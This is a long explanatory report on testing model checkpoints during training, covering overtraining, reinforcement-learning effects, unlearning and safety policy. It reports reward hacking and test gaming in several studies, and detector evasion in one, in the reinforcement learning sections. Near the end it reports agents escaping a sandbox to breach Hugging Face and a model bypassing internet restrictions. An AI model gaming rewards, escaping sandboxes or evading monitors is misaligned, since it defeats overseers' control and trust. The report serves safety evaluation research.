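Their main example is OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. They took checkpoints from its pre-training and fine-tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an AI assistant. The base model improved throughout pre-training on every task they tested. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It was roughly level with the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the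 second half of pre-training produced no net gain after fine-tuning.

The differences are small, but Springer and colleagues averaged three fine-tuning runs and chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint separately. When they taught the same model to answer questions about images, it kept improving at that task but did worse on some of the ordinary tests.

They attribute the losses to progressive sensitivity, meaning that a given change to a model's parameters does more damage the longer the model has trained. To test this, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise increased prediction error more in models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

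These invented figures show how growing sensitivity can reverse the benefit of more training:

| Pre-training tokens (billions) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the base model | 3.60 | 3.40 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Loss added by changing the parameters | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Loss after the change | 3.70 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.65 |

As pretraining continues, the base model improves by less and less, while the damage from later changes to its parameters keeps growing. After 40 billion tokens, the damage grows faster than the base model improves. Springer and colleagues found, with both noise and fine-tuning, that a larger change to the parameters makes this turning point come earlier. Gentler fine-tuning delays it, but may also leave the model worse at the new task.

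### Token count or learning rate

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoints had seen more text and had also trained at lower rates. Springer and colleagues point this out themselves. A year later, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argued in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling learning rate causes much of the problem.

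Their argument rests on sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their current values. A model with one parameter w and a loss of ½hw² shows why the learning rate matters. The best value of w is 0, and h is the sharpness. With learning rate η, each training step does this:

new w = (1 − ηh) × old w

If the learning rate η times the sharpness h is greater than 2, each step lands farther from the best value than the one before, so training can't settle anywhere with a sharpness above 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, and at 0.01 it is 200, so lowering the rate lets the model settle into a much narrower valley. If the developer then fine-tunes at a higher rate, the steps can be too big for that valley. With a sharpness of 100, a rate of 0.03 doubles the distance from the bottom at every step, while a rate of 0.005 halves it. Nobody has proved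 that large language models follow this rule, because their training methods are more complicated.

Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding a little random noise to the parameters and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, which is close to Springer and colleagues' own test. Both groups agree that later checkpoints are more fragile, but they disagree about why. Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and then lowered it. The model's sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of training tokens were the main cause, forgetting should also have grown during the long constant period.

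However, this is one model, and developers often also change the data towards the end of training. Rofin and colleagues say they can't claim a causal link. Their explanation also doesn't fully account for the small-model experiments, in which Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run and still found more damage after longer training. But longer runs of that kind also spend more steps at low learning rates, so those experiments don't separate the effect of training length from that of low rates either.

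Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea by intervention. They pre-trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with different learning-rate schedules, tried a wide range of fine-tuning rates on each, and kept the best result. Some models had two stages of training (pre-training, then fine-tuning) and some had an extra stage on selected data in between. These are the average scores of the models with a constant rate, compared with the best result from any schedule that lowered it:

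| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, two stages | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion, two stages | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, three stages | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, three stages | −2.1 | +1.1 |

A developer who chose a schedule by its base score would have picked the wrong one in all four cases. The gains are only about a point, and the smallest could easily be noise, but they are all in the same direction. Yano and colleagues also found that the models trained with a constant rate were less sharp. The benchmarks before and after fine-tuning were different here too, so the reversal doesn't show that performance on any one test changed direction.

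This may help explain why 801-30B did not follow OLMo-1B's pattern. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for the first 11.5 trillion tokens, which covers every checkpoint they compared. Rofin and colleagues' account would predict the model's steady gains after fine-tuning, although it also differs from OLMo-1B in size, design and data.

### How general the effect is

Springer and colleagues did not find catastrophic overtraining in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger models may not have trained long enough to show it. Larger models may also be less vulnerable.

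Other evidence suggests that heavily trained models gain less from later training, but the threshold varies between studies. Qi and colleagues found that the benefits of more pre-training levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and that performance after post-training might even fall on some tasks. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) further trained existing models from three families on newer text to teach them recent facts. Models that had already seen more tokens per parameter tended to gain less (a rank correlation of −0.63), and the most heavily trained one, Llama 3.2 1B, got worse. Llama 3.1 8B did not fit the pattern, and the models differed in design and data quality, so the paper doesn't claim that the token ratio is the cause.

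Because of overtraining, a low score after fine-tuning has two possible explanations. The checkpoint may have learned less, or it may have learned just as much and lost more of it during fine-tuning. The score before fine-tuning helps to tell these apart. If that score keeps rising from one checkpoint to the next while the fine-tuned score falls, the evaluator should repeat the fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. If the fall then disappears, the model had become more sensitive to fine-tuning without becoming less able. Using a fixed learning rate keeps the procedure identical for every checkpoint, but it can lower the scores of those that training has made more sensitive to parameter changes.

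### Predicting an ability before it appears

Fine-tuning can also give an early sign of what larger models will do. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) forecasts emergent abilities by measuring how much earlier they appear after fine-tuning on different amounts of data. The researchers then extend the pattern to ordinary prompting, where the model sees only a few examples. In an invented case, an ability appears at 1 unit of pre-training compute after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2 units after 1,000, and at 4 units after 100. Each tenfold cut in data doubles the compute required, so if the pattern holds, a model with only 10 examples will need 8 units. The researchers can predict this without training a model that large. They fit their own formula, which they call an emergence law, to the results for each task.

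Researchers tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and only in some cases were its forecasts accurate at up to four times the compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so four times the compute could mean a model with twice the parameters trained on twice the text. The researchers already knew that larger models could do all four tasks, but an evaluator studying a new and possibly dangerous ability would have to fine-tune models on examples of it without knowing whether it would ever appear through ordinary training.

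### Estimating scores from a model's internals

All these methods are slow because they require training copies, generating thousands of answers, or both. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid most of that work by training a probe, a small network that uses the main model's internal activity as it processes a question to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. The main model doesn't have to write an answer.

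Liu and colleagues had a checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B answer each training question eight times, and trained the probe to predict the share of correct answers. They then tested the probe on new questions from six benchmarks. Their measure of accuracy, AUROC, is the chance that the probe gives a higher estimate to a question the model usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

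The best probe averaged 0.789, compared with 0.580 for a prediction based on the model's loss. Its scores ranged from 0.674 on MMLU to 0.916 on HumanEval, though the HumanEval test had only 64 problems. A probe trained on the checkpoint from step 200,000 still scored 0.751 on the final checkpoint. Once trained, the probe cut the time to evaluate a checkpoint from about 47 minutes to 3.

Ranking questions is not the same as tracking a model, however. A probe could get a good AUROC by learning which questions are hard, and hard questions tend to stay hard throughout training. To follow an ability over time, it also has to notice when the model's overall score changes. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the parameters of one checkpoint:

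| | Actual average score | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Some noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

The actual score fell by more than 20 points and the estimate by only 6, while the probes' AUROC stayed above 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest running the probe frequently, since it takes little compute, to warn of serious damage. At the same ratio, a real fall of 4 points would lower the estimate by little more than 1, so an evaluator should treat even a small drop as a reason to run the full test. A flat estimate would not rule out a moderate loss of ability.

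## Changes made by reinforcement learning, removal methods and new versions

Suppose a model scores 50% on a programming test before a round of reinforcement learning and 62% after it. The developer can't yet attribute the gain to the reward, because any extra training on programming problems might have raised the score. To check, the developer can train a copy of the original model on the same problems for the same number of steps, but with random rewards. If the copy reaches 58%, the real reward accounts for only 4 of the 12 points. The evaluator should also keep the original model and retest it alongside the others, because a change in its score would mean that the test has changed.

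Attempts to remove an ability need the same controls, and so do comparisons between released versions.

### Forked runs from one checkpoint

The best way to isolate a cause is to start several runs from one checkpoint and change a single thing in each. Because these forked runs share the same training up to the checkpoint, any difference between them comes from the change or from chance.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used this design to test whether a model can learn mathematics without an answer key. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on the GSM8K school problems. Some copies earned a reward when their answer matched the key. For the others, the reward depended on the probability the model itself gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Everything else was the same. With either reward, accuracy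 rose from about 30% to over 90%, and the curves stayed close together.

Chance can make identical branches look very different. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that five of eight world-model runs with identical code collapsed, while their prediction error on held-out data kept falling. World models are networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to an action. One random seed led to a collapse on one type of graphics card but not on another. If each run has a five-in-eight chance of collapsing, two identical branches have a 47% chance of ending with one collapsed and one healthy. A developer with a single run per branch could easily attribute that difference to whatever they had changed.

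If the branches differ in two ways, repeating the runs can't separate the effects of those differences. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares reinforcement learning from two checkpoints that started with different rates of cheating because their fine-tuning data differed. The paper notes that the fine-tuning also changed how the models responded to later updates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting rate.

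Ruling out one cause doesn't prove another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose training reward held at about 0.50 while its exact-match score on new questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, and which later collapsed. The developers suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off, so they doubled it, but the collapse recurred. They concluded that the reward was the cause. That is plausible, but a fork with a different reward and the same length limit would have provided better evidence.

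### When the reward rises and quality falls

The reward in reinforcement learning is usually a proxy for what the developer wants. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained a model to make slide presentations with a set of software tools. One tool reviewed the slides and always reported success, while more productive tools could fail and lower the model's reward. The model came to use the review tool almost exclusively. Its average reward rose from −0.66 in steps 150–199 to −0.11 in steps 400–449, by which time it had largely stopped making slides. The checkpoint from step 200 was still usable.

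Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this kind of decline develops. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Collecting enough human opinions to check the results would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, trained a language model to please the proxies, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, roughly following this formula:

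gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the language model's outputs have moved from those of the original (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly they run out. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| Distance from the original model (d) | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
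| Gold score | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The gold score returns to its starting value once the model has moved about 2.7 times as far as it had at the peak, whatever the constants. Larger proxy models generally led to better gold scores. Making the language model larger hardly changed the distance at which the score peaked.

Gao and colleagues also made a forecast, which is rare in this field. They used a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They chose a formula for it using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The study's main weakness is that the gold model always gives the same answer the same score, whereas people's scores vary. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the study produced no explicit law for the amount of preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model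 Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

Rentschler and Roberts saw the same thing when they trained the self-judging model for much longer. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy eventually dropped sharply. The model had filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer must be correct, and the judge accepted them. Averaging the judgments of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

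They then gave the judge the true answers to a small share of the training problems. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable over the longer run, and with 1% it fell only slightly. These runs differed from the collapsing one only in the answers given to the judge, so the judge's weaknesses caused the collapse, and long training does not inevitably lead to one. An evaluator who had stopped when accuracy first levelled off would have seen no difference between the rewards.

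A better grader can also help when there is no answer key. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two medical models every 50 steps on the same 1,000 examples from HealthBench, a benchmark with marking criteria written by doctors. The model trained with a weak grader improved and then declined, while the one trained with a strong grader stayed near its peak.

### Gaps between reward and quality

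A gap between the proxy reward and true quality doesn't by itself show that training is doing harm. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical model's true score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, when the proxy was already about 29 points higher. The true score then fell as the proxy rose to 72%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) includes runs in which the proxy was wrong throughout, in one case far too low, but true performance stayed level with the control.

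*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore suggests subtracting the gap that existed before training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the automatic checker accepted 69.5% of answers before reinforcement learning, but only 30.5% were correct, a gap of 39 points. Afterwards it accepted 99.4%, but only 2.2% were correct, a gap of 97 points. Training added 58 of those points, and all five seeds showed the same pattern. The evaluator should still report both scores, since a gap can widen while quality stays the same.

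*RHyVE* (2026) recommends reporting performance at the best checkpoint, at the final checkpoint and over the last part of training, because a single score can't show whether the model kept its gains.

### Classifying the change between two checkpoints

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, sorts the change between two checkpoints by whether the reward and an outside judge's score went up or down. The judge was a Claude model that rated answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The language models were about the size of GPT-2, and each checkpoint answered the same 64 prompts. The table shows the results for the most aggressive training setting, which had no penalty for moving away from the original model:

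| | Judge's score rises | Judge's score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises | Stable alignment: 26 | Reward hacking: 37 |
| Reward falls | Proxy under-alignment: 30 | Optimisation collapse: 27 |

"Proxy under-alignment" means the answer improved but the reward model's score did not reflect the improvement. In another 136 cases, at least one of the two scores hardly moved.

These categories are useful because they call for different responses. If both scores fall, the training process may be unstable, and a better reward model might not help. But the counts are close to what chance would produce. If the reward and the judge's score moved independently, and each was equally likely to rise or fall, every category would contain about 30 cases, and a split at least as uneven as the real one would occur about half the time. The judge also rated each answer only once, so some of the changes could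 be noise in the ratings.

Some of the reward hacking didn't show up in the averages. Between steps 600 and 1,000 of the aggressive run, the reward rose and the judge's score fell on 12 of the 64 prompts, which looks like reward hacking. But the average reward fell and the average judge's score rose.

Abahana also tried to predict reward hacking from measurements taken before each change, such as previous scores and answer length. Given one change with reward hacking and one without, the predictor rated the first as more likely to be reward hacking 82% of the time (a ROC-AUC of 0.82). It would be less useful in practice than this suggests, because reward hacking was rare. The published rates imply that the test set had about 38 cases among 576 changes, and that the predictor caught 30 of them but raised about 150 false alarms. The data used to build and test the predictor came from the same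 prompts and training runs, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a new run. Abahana recommends it only for choosing which cases to examine more closely.

Two other projects tried to give earlier warnings. *SimHack* (2026) uses earlier runs in the same environment to predict the step at which half of a model's outputs will exploit the reward. How often the model cheats before training is not enough to predict this, because the rest of the training setup also matters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated how likely a model was to use particular exploits while they were still too rare to observe directly. The early estimates were far too low, often by orders of magnitude, but their upward trend correctly identified which exploits would later appear. EleutherAI cautions that real training may be harder to predict than its experiment.

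### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Even when reinforcement learning improves true performance, the model may only have become more consistent at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Evaluators sometimes use pass@k to smooth a noisy curve, but with k in the hundreds it also estimates how many problems a model can solve at all.

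The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a single training run that Yue and colleagues tracked, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell.

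An invented test of 100 problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model has a 10% chance of solving any of the problems on each attempt. The trained model has an 80% chance on 60 of them but never solves the other 40:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 9 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 61% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 48% | 60% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were reaching correct answers by luck. They read the working for the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They also made the trained model's answers more random, in case they were too repetitive. This helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when given many attempts. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did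 increase the number of problems the model could solve.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can narrow the range of problems a model solves, but a low pass@256 doesn't prove that an ability is gone. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 23% chance of solving it within 256. The practical value of the base model's extra range depends on whether someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run 256 programs and keep one that passes the tests, but a person asking for medical advice can't easily tell which of 256 conflicting answers is right.

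Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would change the result. Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* that it does. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original was weak. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the trained model could solve the same range of problems or a narrower one, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

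How training works helps explain both results. Common methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that eight attempts will all fail, leaving nothing to reinforce. Reinforcement learning therefore has trouble teaching a model to solve problems far beyond its current ability. Training on easier problems first might bring harder ones within reach, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for this approach.

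Too much fine-tuning beforehand can also leave reinforcement learning with little variety to work with. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, ran the same reinforcement learning from checkpoints with different amounts of fine-tuning. In one model family, the best pass@10 the checkpoints reached fell from 81% to 48% as the earlier fine-tuning got longer. The checkpoints with the highest single-attempt scores before reinforcement learning tended to end up worst. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a checkpoint fine-tuned for 16 passes over the data scored higher than one fine-tuned for eight, but collapsed during reinforcement learning.

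On current evidence, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already shows occasionally. Long or carefully ordered training can probably go further, especially when the model starts out weak. No experiment has settled how far, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. If a base model would need a million attempts to solve a problem, some researchers would say it already has the ability, and others would say that training created it.

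### Suppression and removal

A low score after an intervention may mean that the model has lost an ability or that it has stopped using it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a clear case of the second. The researchers rewarded programming models for passing an incomplete set of tests. The pass rate on those tests rose to 86%, while the rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

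In other runs, Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests partway through training. The visible cheating subsided, but the model could still explain, when asked about a given solution, how a flawed test might accept a wrong answer. When they brought back the incomplete tests, the cheating quickly returned. Someone who measured only how often the model cheated while the complete tests were in use would have thought the problem was solved.

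A low cheating rate can also mean that the detector is missing cases. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising the cheating that a detector caught led models to cheat in ways it didn't catch. The same problem could affect the result in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its latest models, which says that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout the final reinforcement learning run. The developers gave no reward for confirmed cheating, so training discouraged the same cheating that the 2% figure counts. They also regularly looked for new shortcuts, which makes the figure more credible, but results from a separate detector not used in training would be better evidence.

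Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, usually by training it to do badly on a subject while preserving its other abilities. Developers might use them to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A score near zero on a four-option test after unlearning is suspicious, because guessing would score 25%. The model may be refusing to answer, or it may still recognise the right option and avoid it.

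Even a score of 25% doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found that a model could recover most of its lost accuracy without being given the answers again, so the information must still have been in its parameters.

Developers can instead keep the information out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data for some of them. The unfiltered models served as a control. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without noticeable harm to unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much further training on the subject as models protected by existing methods applied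 after pre-training.

This resistance is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than a low test score, because a model that has only suppressed knowledge should regain it with less training than a model that never learned it would need. But filtering can't fix an existing model, and a filter may miss relevant text or remove harmless text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection if the model can search the web.

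### Comparing released versions

Users of a commercial model usually can't see what the developer changed between versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got much worse.

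Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, although neither can tell primes from other numbers. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them not prime. The model's usual answer had changed, which looked like a lost skill on the original test.

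Chen, Zaharia and Zou later balanced the test by adding 500 numbers that were not prime. Accuracy on the balanced test fell from 84% to 51%, a drop of 33 points instead of 95. A model would get the June score by giving nearly the same answer every time. But the March score is too high for a model that always answers "prime", so this test suggests that performance really did fall. The researchers partly attribute the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to work step by step. That would change performance under one kind of prompt, but the underlying capability might have stayed the same.

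Their programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The drop would matter to a company whose software ran the output directly, but it doesn't show that the model had become worse at programming.

Comparisons are harder still if the provider changes a model without announcing it. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists silent updates among the causes of failures that users don't notice. It also cites a study of AI agents whose accuracy held at 86–88% over five rounds of testing, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed a 6.5-fold fall in the variety of their outputs.

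The open Olmo models allow a better-controlled comparison. Olmo 3.1 Think is the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think with more reinforcement learning on the same data, so the extra training is the only planned difference between them. The Allen Institute for AI reported gains in mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, though the comparison rests on a single extended run. The parameters of both versions are public, so anyone can give them a new test under identical conditions, which GPT-4's users could not do once OpenAI had withdrawn the old versions.

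## How checkpoint tests inform safety decisions

Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), the long report that accompanies a major release, describes three kinds: checkpoints that had been through broad safety training, "helpful-only" versions without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the release candidate.

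The helpful-only versions matter because a refusal can look like an inability. Suppose a model could answer 60 out of 100 questions about a dangerous virus, but safety training makes it refuse 50 of those 60. It would score 10, and anyone who found a way around the refusals would have a model that scores 60.

Anthropic found that different checkpoints were strong in different areas. Some did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. It therefore took every checkpoint's scores into account, and many of the dangerous-capability results it published come from whichever checkpoint scored highest. These invented scores show the effect:

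| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 62 | 40 |
| Later checkpoint | 55 | 51 |
| Release candidate | 54 | 47 |
| Highest score | 62 | 51 |

The bottom row takes the best scores from different checkpoints, so no single checkpoint has all of them. Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate the danger, which is a sensible way to err when the ability is dangerous. It also guards against releasing a model whose scores have only dipped temporarily.

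But the highest score doesn't show whether an ability was rising or falling when training ended. A biology score that peaked at 62 and then fell has different implications for the next model than one that reached 62 and was still rising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, says the company's final decisions generally draw on "trends observed during training" as well as the release candidate's abilities, and the earlier card has the same wording. By default, though, both cards report results only for the final checkpoint, and readers can't check a trend from a single score. Publishing the full series of scores for each dangerous ability would require little extra testing, because Anthropic already has them.

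A trend also stops being useful when the test becomes too easy. Anthropic has a scale of precautions called AI Safety Levels, and it released Opus 4.6 under level 3. One threshold for stricter precautions was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models that scored below certain levels on its benchmarks, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. The company relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. This is fairly weak evidence, because if one in ten of all employees had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would still have been unanimous about 19% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty and also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage to the standard that would apply if the model had crossed the threshold.

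### Models that act before release

A test just before release comes too late if the model can do harm during development. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part and that the main driver was a research model used only inside OpenAI. A safety process tied to public release might never have covered that research model.

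A second incident happened during training itself, on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A model got past restrictions on the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training of its most capable models.

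OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI already knew about the July attack when it strengthened the system.

Monitoring checks whether a model is doing something it shouldn't, while a capability test on a checkpoint shows what the model could do if it tried. A developer needs the test results to decide how strong a sandbox has to be before the next stage of training starts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, gave two reasons for greater caution: the attack on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that Astra, which had not yet been released, might reach the highest level of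 cyber risk on the company's own scale. A result from an unfinished model had helped to change the pace of development.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. OpenAI describes safety cases for AI as an aspiration, partly because new levels of ability bring new and complex behaviour.

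The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which they would block further progress. After a safety analysis, they would also use checkpoints from current training runs to attack their own sandboxes. This is a good use of a checkpoint, because an older model might miss a gap that the model in training could find. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release.

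### Trigger points in the European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed public commitments to testing during development. It describes how developers can comply with the European Union's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways.

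Developers who sign the code commit to two levels of testing. At the lighter level, they run tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them. Trigger points can be based on elapsed time, the amount of training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute the model uses to answer, or which tools it can use. These tests don't have to meet the code's detailed standards for evaluations, but a worrying result can lead to a full assessment.

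In the full assessment, signatories identify and analyse the risks, then decide whether they are acceptable. They must complete this assessment before they put the model on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they must repeat it if their reasons for accepting the risk will no longer hold, or if the way people use the model changes substantially.

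The choice of trigger affects which changes the tests can detect. Olmo 3's larger model spent about 47 days in base training and about nine in post-training. A test every 10 days would produce four results during base training and only one during post-training, three days in. It could miss most of the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes last. Testing each time total training compute doubles has a similar weakness, because the last gap between tests covers half the run's compute. Adding a test at the end of each stage would fix the first problem, and setting a maximum gap between tests would fix the second.

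Signatories to the code also define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. Their decisions must include a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. They commit to continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and to act early if they can foresee that it soon won't be.

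Suppose two models both score 40 on a test of a dangerous ability, and the developer has set a limit of 50. The first scored 38, 39 and 40 at its last three checkpoints, and the second scored 20, 30 and 40. If those trends continued, the first would reach the limit after about ten more test intervals, and the second after only one. The final scores alone would not show this difference.

### When companies test again

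METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically plan to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after deployment. The companies differ in what prompts a new assessment.

Under the policy in force for Opus 4.8, Anthropic has to publish a risk analysis in certain cases, including when a model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic concentrated on what had changed since its latest full risk report. This avoids repeating work, but it depends on comparing the models fairly. An overall comparison can also miss a rise in a single dangerous ability, so each ability needs its own comparison.

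According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise a report if further post-training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. The second commitment is more important because six months is a long time at the current rate of development. Anthropic, for example, published system cards for at least four models between February and the end of May 2026.

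OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a narrower scope than the company's newer rules on training. It covers released models, and internal ones only in some cases where the concern is that a model could get around oversight. The model that drove the July attack shows why internal use needs a trigger that doesn't depend on whether the developer plans a release.

### How long a clean result lasts

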